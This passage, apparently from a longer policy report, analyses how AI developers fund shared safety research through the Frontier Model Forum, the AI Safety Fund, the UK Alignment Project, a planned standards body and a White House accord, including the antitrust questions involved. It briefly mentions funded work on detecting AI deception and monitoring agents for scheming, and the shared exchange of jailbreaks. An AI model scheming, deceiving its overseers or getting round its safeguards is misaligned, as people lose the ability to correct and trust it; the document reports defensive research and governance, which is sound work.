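The Forum doesn't publish how it sets dues, but its totals suggest a flat fee. It collected $2 million in dues between July 2023 and June 2024, according to a tax filing reproduced by Siviq, a website that compiles records on nonprofits. That would be $500,000 from each of the four founders if they paid equally. The same fee from Amazon and Meta would bring the total to $3 million, which matches the Forum's revenue for the 2025 financial year. The filing also shows that $500,000 was still outstanding in June 2024, which equals one such payment. This is only a guess from round numbers, and the members may divide the bill some other way.

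Equal payments divided the developers in the worked example, but a $500,000 fee would be too low to cause much of a dispute among companies of this size or to pay for much research.

Each member appoints one director, so Anthropic has as many seats as Google. The filing also lists the executive director, Chris Meserole, as a director and counts five voting directors. The Forum doesn't publish what majority it needs to raise fees or approve a project, or whether one company can veto a decision. The voting rule may matter less than it did in the worked example, because members can leave once their commitment ends, so even a large majority would hesitate to demand more than the least willing member would pay.

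The Forum's directors probably have limited power over their companies' budgets. Four of the six company representatives listed on its board in the annual report work on policy or public affairs. By contrast, chief executives sit on INPO's board and approve its dues.

The Forum spent about $1 million in its first year, including roughly $400,000 on staff and $200,000 on lawyers. By the end of July 2026, it had published 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. One brief describes an emerging agreement among developers on when a model's knowledge of biology calls for further tests or stronger safeguards. Members also send experts to the Forum's working groups. The Forum's income doesn't include the value of the experts' time, so the fees understate what the companies contribute.

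### Where the Safety Fund's money went

The Forum's fees are separate from the AI Safety Fund, which the four founders and several philanthropic donors set up in October 2023 with more than $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists these donors as Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the McGovern Foundation and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. By December 2025, the Forum put the total at $12 million.

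The Forum doesn't publish how much of the fund's money came from the companies and how much from the donors. Even if the companies had given all of it, they would have contributed an average of only $3 million each.

The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran the fund at first. It began the first round of grants in April 2024 and invited particular researchers to take part. Twelve recipients shared $4 million for work on biological risks, tests for other dangerous capabilities and ways to detect deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

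The fund helped pay for SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, many with original photographs from laboratory work. Meta and xAI cite SecureBio's tests, but neither is among the fund's listed supporters. This looks like free riding, although Meta pays fees to the Forum and both companies may have bought licences from SecureBio. Another grant paid Nemesys Insights to write roughly 1,000 prompts that test whether a model would help someone misuse bacteria. As of December 2025, Nemesys had not released them because reviewers were still checking whether publication would be dangerous.

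The second round was an open competition. A notice to researchers, UC Santa Cruz's *Open Call Meridian Institute AI Safety Fund Awards* (2024), describes calls for work on biosecurity and cybersecurity. The fund also invited proposals on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images. More than 100 teams applied, and 11 received a total of more than $5.2 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* gives the titles of their projects:

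- Apollo Research is building monitors that look for signs of scheming in an AI agent's behaviour, without access to the model's internal workings.
- The California Institute of Technology is developing a way to detect proteins designed to mimic dangerous ones.
- Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

Applications closed in January 2025. In June, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The grants came in November, ten months after applications closed, which is a long wait in a field where a new model can make a test obsolete.

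The change of manager also created a possible conflict of interest. The fund's grants now come from an organisation whose board is mostly employees of the companies whose models the researchers study. Nothing in the list of grants suggests that the members avoided awkward subjects, since several grants pay researchers to look for weaknesses in models like theirs. But a researcher who hopes for another grant may be reluctant to embarrass a member.

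The fund follows good practice in other respects. It pays outside researchers, so a grant doesn't free up a developer's own money for racing, as it could in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. It also planned to publish research results. But one early rule limited its usefulness. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund would support research only on model versions that developers had already deployed. Outside researchers therefore couldn't use a grant to find a danger before a model's release.

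The two rounds total about $9.2 million, which leaves at most $2.8 million of the $12 million. The Forum says it has allocated more than $10 million, which may include running costs or separate grants. It plans to spend the rest on narrowly defined projects that remove urgent obstacles to safety research.

### How small the fund is

The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $12 million, the size of the Safety Fund, in less than three hours, and the Forum's annual income in about 40 minutes.

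OpenAI can afford less than its revenue suggests, because it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter. The founders were also much smaller when they made their pledges in 2023. But the fund has hardly grown since then, whereas a levy would have grown with their revenue. At Sematech's basic rate of 1% of sales, OpenAI would owe $100 million for that quarter. Even with Sematech's cap, it would owe $15 million a year, five times the Forum's income from all its members.

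The fund also looks small compared with what a developer could lose in a catastrophe. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026, valued at $1.3 trillion. If a catastrophe would wipe out that value, lowering its probability by one in 100,000 is worth $13 million to Anthropic's shareholders. If the fund lowered the probability by even that much, they would gain from paying for all of it themselves. Nobody knows whether the fund has that much effect, and a share price is only a rough measure of what a company could lose.

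Free riding could explain why the fund is small, but the developers may instead prefer to do safety research themselves. Their own staff can study models before release, and the work may also improve their products. The developers publish some of this work, as Anthropic did with Petri. If the companies spend far more on their own research than through the fund, the fund's size is a poor measure of their total effort. There is no public figure for their total spending on shared safety research.

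A developer that funds and publishes a good deal of its own safety research may still free ride by neglecting work that would mainly protect other companies and the public.

A shortage of good proposals could also keep a fund small. The Safety Fund received more than 100 applications for 11 grants, so it did not lack applicants, though some of the rejected proposals may have been weak. The companies may also doubt that grants to outsiders do much good, or worry about antitrust law.

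A better test would be how developers react to one another's payments. If free riding explains the small fund, a developer should give less when its rivals give more, but it should give more if they have promised to match every dollar it gives. Public figures can't be used for this test because the Forum doesn't reveal what each company paid.

### Warnings that cost little to share

The Forum's members have found it easier to share information than to raise money. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about three kinds of danger, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes:

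- Weaknesses in AI models, such as jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards.
- Threats, such as attempts to steal a model or gain unauthorised access to it.
- Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.

Such a warning is an unusually cheap shared good. Suppose a developer has spent $100,000 finding a new jailbreak for its own use, and explaining it to five rivals would cost another $2,000. Since the $100,000 is already spent, the developer gains from sharing if it values the lower risk of a common disaster at more than $2,000. It would gain from funding a new $100,000 project that mainly helped other companies only if its own benefit exceeded the full $100,000.

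A member that shares its findings can also expect to receive others' in return. If six companies each find ten different jailbreaks and share them all, each knows of 60 to defend against instead of ten. Because the exchange is private, members could in principle exclude a company that never contributes, which makes the exchange more like a club good than a published test is.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, information about security flaws and improved safety procedures. They have also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes. The Forum doesn't publish how many warnings each company sends, so one or two members could be supplying most of them.

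Members of the agreement still have a reason to free ride on each other's search for flaws. A company that receives its rivals' discoveries may assign fewer people to the search. If every member did so, they would find fewer flaws in total, even if they shared every one.

Companies may also hesitate to reveal a weakness that could embarrass them or help an attacker. The Forum's procedures are meant to keep the exchange confidential, protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole told a congressional subcommittee that all six members had joined the agreement, and called for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. Legal uncertainty has therefore not stopped the exchange, but may still limit it.

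The Forum plans to try the exchange with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. A payment requirement might discourage them, and sending a warning to one more company costs almost nothing.

The members have also produced a common scale for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is when it could help with a cyberattack. Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, and how easy it is to discover and use. Developers can then fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar scores and is inviting public comments until 21 December 2026. Anyone can use the scale, including developers that pay no fees. Three of the Forum's members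 are also planning a separate body for safety standards.

### A fund run by a public body

In the UK, a government body chooses which research to support, and companies contribute money. The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from several governments, companies and charities. The project funds research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. In February 2026, new contributions brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

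| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | October 2023 | July 2025 |
| Total money | $12 million | £27 million (about $36 million) |
| Who runs it | Meridian Institute, then the Forum | UK AI Security Institute |
| Forum members that contributed | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Number of grants | 23 in two rounds | 60 in one round |
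| Average grant | About $400,000 | About £450,000 ($600,000) |

GovConExec's *OpenAI, Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project to Strengthen Safe AI Development* gives the dollar total. At the same exchange rate, OpenAI gave about $7.5 million, more than twice what it would have paid if the four founders had split the entire Safety Fund equally.

The other contributors include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, two British research agencies, Schmidt Sciences and several smaller funders. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists neither Google nor Meta, although both could use the results. As with the Safety Fund, most individual contributions are not public, so the developers' money can't be fully separated from everyone else's.

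The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and then had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess them. It could support only 60, which suggests that some worthwhile research lacked money.

A public body has reason to consider harm to people outside the industry, which developers voting on their own fund would ignore. It can also pay for work far from any current product. The Safety Fund has concentrated on tests, monitors and studies of existing systems. The Alignment Project also supports mathematicians and economists, and one of its grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit designing a new kind of AI system meant to be safe from the start. Trout expected a mutual insurer to neglect such work and leave it to governments.

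Public control doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded LawZero, sits on the project's advisory board, as does a Google DeepMind employee. The reviewers and the moderation board, rather than the advisory board, assessed the applications.

Government money can also replace private money. In the worked example, a developer with a stake of 100 would pay 6.9 into the fund on its own. If a government put in 3 first, the developer would pay only 3.9, and the total would still be 6.9. Contrary to this prediction, OpenAI and Microsoft joined after others had committed £15 million. They may have valued the publicity, or trusted the institute to choose good projects and wanted to avoid the work of running a fund themselves. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, said the contribution complements the company's internal work on alignment.

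The Alignment Project still depends on voluntary contributions and public spending decisions. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute planned to open a second round that summer. But the institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A compulsory levy would give researchers steadier funding unless the companies voted to end it.

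## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would write safety standards for the most capable AI models. The plan grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, for a testing organisation that developers would mostly pay for and the US government would oversee. By early December 2026 the companies had not published a fee formula, an allocation of board seats or voting rules. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the regulator Hassabis took as a model, has detailed rules on all three.

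### From an essay to a working group

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) calls for a US body to test frontier models. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The rules could cover foreign models and open ones, which anyone can download, but would exempt models below the frontier. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

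Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need leading experts and a great deal of computing power. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Independent members would hold a majority, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), which interviewed Hassabis. The common tests would count as shared safety research. Beyond those tests, the essay only encourages each developer to fund enough safety research of its own.

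OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all responded favourably. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the White House was considering such a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which also supervises FINRA. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

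On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Most other details come from unnamed people, who told The Information that the talks had begun before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination on 12 September (*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight.

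李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* relays more of that second article for a Chinese financial news site. The White House plan reportedly stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. The working group was discussing candidates for the top posts, including former White House advisers from both parties, but had not yet approached all of them.

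| | Stated publicly | Reported from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | OpenAI, working with Anthropic and Google | The same three |
| Name | None | Standards Authority for Frontier AI (provisional) |
| Launch | Hassabis hoped for 2026 | End of 2026 or early 2027 |
| Government role | Hassabis wanted federal oversight | No oversight |
| Work | Hassabis wanted the body to test models | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors; the group hasn't decided whether to run tests itself |
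| Funding | Hassabis expected most of it from industry | No details |
| Board | Hassabis wanted an independent majority | Candidates for top posts, but no seat numbers |
| Voting rule | No details | No details |
| Members | Hassabis wanted it open to any frontier developer | Undecided; the first assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-model developers |

The companies don't appear to have announced a launch since. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), Hassabis stopped running Google's AI efforts in August, is now DeepMind's chair, and plans to spend more time on policy.

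### How FINRA raises money and counts votes

FINRA is a private, nonprofit organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. Under federal law, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join it. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules and can change them.

FINRA charges its members mainly according to their revenue, trading and number of registered brokers. Its by-laws divide a firm's annual revenue into bands. Before a series of increases that began in 2022, a firm paid $1,200 on its first $1 million and a percentage of each band above that. The rate was highest, at 0.26%, on revenue between $25 million and $50 million, fell to 0.04% between $100 million and $5 billion, and rose to 0.09% above $25 billion.

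| Annual revenue | Income charge at the old rates | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $12,000 | 0.12% |
| $100 million | $121,000 | 0.12% |
| $5 billion | $1.9 million | 0.04% |
| $40 billion | $22.7 million | 0.06% |

The trading charge is a small fraction of a cent for each share sold. A similar charge for AI developers might be based on the computing power they use to train models. It would pay for safety work and make racing slightly more expensive, whereas a charge on revenue mainly takes money from developers that have already won customers.

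FINRA's board has 11 public governors, 10 industry governors and a chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors. Small firms, with up to 150 registered brokers, elect three. Large firms, with at least 500, elect another three, and firms in between elect one. Each firm has one vote within its own group.

About nine in ten members are small, so they could fill all seven seats if every firm voted on every seat. The large firms could fill all seven if votes were allocated by revenue. FINRA's predecessor let each member vote on all the elected seats until 2007, when members gave up that right as part of a merger in which each received $35,000.

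Unlike wool growers, FINRA's members don't vote on what they pay. The board sets the fees and files them with the SEC. A firm that objects can vote for different governors or complain to the SEC, but it can't stop paying and stay in business as a broker. Developers could stop paying the planned AI authority and stay in business unless a law, or perhaps an insurer or large customers, made membership necessary.

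### What the choice would mean for large and small developers

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI authority costs $100 million a year and has five members. Two are large, with revenue of $40 billion each, and three are small, with $1 billion each.

With equal fees, each member pays $20 million, which is 0.05% of a large developer's revenue and 2% of a small one's. With fees proportional to revenue, a large developer pays $48.2 million and a small one $1.2 million. FINRA's old income charge would be nearly proportional to revenue, at $22.7 million for each large developer and about $450,000 for each small one, but it would raise less than half of the budget.

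Control of the budget then depends on the voting rule. If each member has one vote, the three small developers have a majority. If votes follow revenue, each large developer has about 48% of them and needs the other large developer or two small ones to form a majority.

| | One vote per developer | Votes weighted by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fees | The small developers can keep the budget low, because each extra $10 million costs every member $2 million | The large developers can double the budget, which costs each of them another 0.05% of revenue and each small one another 2% |
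| Fees proportional to revenue | The small developers can raise the budget while paying less than 4% of it | The large developers pay over 96% of the bill and can control both the budget and the standards |

Equal fees with weighted votes would pose the greatest risk to competition, because large developers could use the cost of safety work to force small ones out of the market. Proportional fees with one vote each would let small developers decide how to spend money that came mostly from large ones. Separate seats for small and large firms, as FINRA has, would avoid both extremes, although with only a few AI developers, a single company might choose the governor who represents its whole size group.

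If fees were based on revenue, a developer that gives its models away would pay very little. Its models can still be dangerous, and testing them may cost as much as testing commercial ones. Charging for each test would recover that cost but might discourage these developers from submitting models while submission is voluntary.

An independent majority on the board would change the incentives more than any rule for counting the developers' votes, because it could consider harm to the public. Suppose that, in the worked example with all revenue pooled, an independent board set the fund at the social optimum of 40.9 and split the bill equally. Each of the three developers could then expect a profit of 86.0, compared with an average of 87.7 if they dissolved the fund and went back to voluntary payments. A board that did what was best for the public would therefore give all three a reason to leave,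 so membership would have to be compulsory.

### The case against letting the leaders write the rules

In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. He accepts that AI needs safeguards but objects to who gets to write them. Large companies already employ the lawyers, security experts and lobbyists that a complicated approval process requires. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes critics' fear of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public end up protecting established companies.

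Smaller developers had a related complaint about the government, which Nolan (2026) reported in August in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. A new authority could repeat the problem if its founders agreed on the tests before anyone else joined.

Rules written by the leaders could also be too lenient. Kahn points to complaints that FINRA protects brokerage firms more than their customers. A former head of enforcement there said some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. FINRA can also label a high-risk broker "restricted", but the consultancy SLCG found that FINRA gave no firm that label in the first year, although at least 13 appeared to qualify.

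Hassabis's proposal addresses part of the criticism. It would exempt start-ups below the frontier and give open-source developers seats on the board. But the body would choose the benchmarks that define the frontier, and a start-up that reached it would face tests its competitors had helped to design.

A stronger reply to critics is that the government should supervise the authority. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Demis Hassabis calls for testing of AI models by Standards Body* (2026) quotes Mark Thomas, who argued that the Frontier Model Forum could become a proper regulator if it had legal authority, compulsory membership and federal oversight. The SEC can overrule FINRA if FINRA's members try to exclude a competitor. Under the reported plan, nobody could overrule the AI authority in this way, so the founders have given up the part of the FINRA model that best answers their critics.

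*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, compares an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. It instead proposes that AI developers pay only for shared testing tools. Money from outside the industry would pay for defining "safe", and institutions that serve the public interest would run the evaluations. Developers would also have to commit funding and access to their models together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either one.

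This would protect the standards from the developers' influence, but governments or donors would have to provide the outside money. It would also limit what developers could gain from a vote on the fund, because they could decide how much to spend on testing tools but couldn't use the same vote to weaken the tests.

### Three regulators as models

Axios compares the planned authority with rival proposals from Amodei and Altman by the regulator cited as a model for each. Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a dangerous model from its first day. Altman wants an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies, and those that failed could lose access to frontier models and markets.

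Each of these regulators also raises money and makes decisions in its own way. The last two columns below describe these existing arrangements, which Amodei and Altman might not copy.

| Proposal | Model | Who pays for the model organisation | Who controls its budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | FAA | Mostly air travellers and airlines, through taxes on tickets and fuel | Congress |
| Hassabis | FINRA | Member firms, through fees | A board with public and industry governors, under the SEC |
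| Altman | IAEA | Member countries, with richer ones paying more | Member countries, with one vote each and a two-thirds majority |

A U.S. agency modeled on the FAA would solve free riding among developers most directly, because Congress could tax all of them and none could opt out. But Congress would have to pass the law and keep approving the agency's budget. An international agency modeled on the IAEA could reach developers outside the United States, though governments might then free ride on each other's safety spending.

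Yoshua Bengio, the founder of LawZero, told Kahn that the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan needs a clear route to compulsory rules. During that stage, a developer that waited up to 30 days for tests would give any rival that skipped them a head start. Amodei has started with a step Anthropic can take alone. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), the company promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems.

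### An accord without a common fund

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended but didn't sign.

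Each company promised four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board of directors that oversees the work.

The accord has no legal force and sets no penalties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026) summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

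The accord contains no common fund and leaves the rewards for winning the race unchanged. It makes each company responsible for its own technology, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This may explain why Zuckerberg could sign it while rejecting industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

Each company will choose its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single testing method. A developer could therefore look for a lenient auditor, and six auditors could each build much the same tests. The signers did promise to meet regularly and agree on standards. If they also let their auditors share tests, the accord could produce some shared safety research without a levy.

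At a meeting with federal officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their controls and will aim to hold a first board committee review.

The government could still take a larger role. The Standard's *Trump names intelligence chief Clayton as AI czar, to head task force* reported in October that a federal task force had 120 days to recommend one. The task force's report is therefore due around the beginning of February, about when the new authority might launch.

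### Joint research, shared revenue and antitrust law

American antitrust law is much more lenient toward a common research fund than toward a revenue pool. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

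The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress has since extended, requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research in antitrust cases. Companies that lose an antitrust case usually owe three times the damage they caused. If they notified the government of a joint research project within 90 days of agreeing on it, they owe only the actual damage. For a project that cost customers $100 million, they would owe $100 million instead of $300 million.

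A fund that pays for common safety tests should fit this law fairly well. Its members would have to be careful with a levy based on revenue, because the law doesn't protect unnecessary exchanges of information about sales and profits. They could give their revenue figures to an independent accountant, who would tell each developer only what it owed.

The law also doesn't protect most agreements that restrict members' other research. Developers can jointly pay for a test of dangerous capabilities, but the law wouldn't protect a promise to do less capability research. Companies can hide such a promise even in a real research project. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of delaying pollution-control technology through an agreement to share research on it. The carmakers settled without a trial.

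Concern for safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. An engineers' association banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978, the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and said that such arguments belonged in Congress. Developers that agreed to slow down could expect the same answer from a court. They face much less legal risk if they jointly ask Congress to slow everyone down, because the law protects lobbying.

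Revenue sharing has an equally discouraging precedent. Two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, kept separate newsrooms but set prices together and split their pooled profits by a fixed formula. The Supreme Court ruled against them in 1969, partly because the pool gave each paper less reason to compete for readers and advertisers. In the worked example, revenue sharing raises the developers' stakes by weakening competition in the same way. Congress exempted struggling newspapers from antitrust law the next year, so AI developers might be able to pool revenue if they persuaded it to pass a similar law.

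Government supervision can also protect an industry body from antitrust suits. In 1975, the Supreme Court let stock exchanges fix brokers' commissions because the SEC had the power to review them. An AI standards authority under the SEC might have had similar protection for some of its rules. A private authority would not, so the failure of the White House plan left the founders with more legal risk and less power over their rivals.

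On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the AI business that includes xAI), alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will have to prove that the companies agreed, because competitors can legally hold the same opinion or even act alike. The private talks about a standards body could become evidence, although talking about tests is not the same as agreeing to slow down.

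The developers disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption. According to the Associated Press, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work does not need to wait for one. Both positions make sense if they concern different activities. Companies can already share tests and fund research together, but they would need much stronger legal protection to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI.

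Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A broad exemption could protect the cartel that Gomez fears. The Justice Department can already tell companies in advance whether it would challenge a specific plan, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the other main antitrust agency, helps lead the federal task force. But guidance from either agency wouldn't stop customers from suing, as the chatbot subscribers have done.
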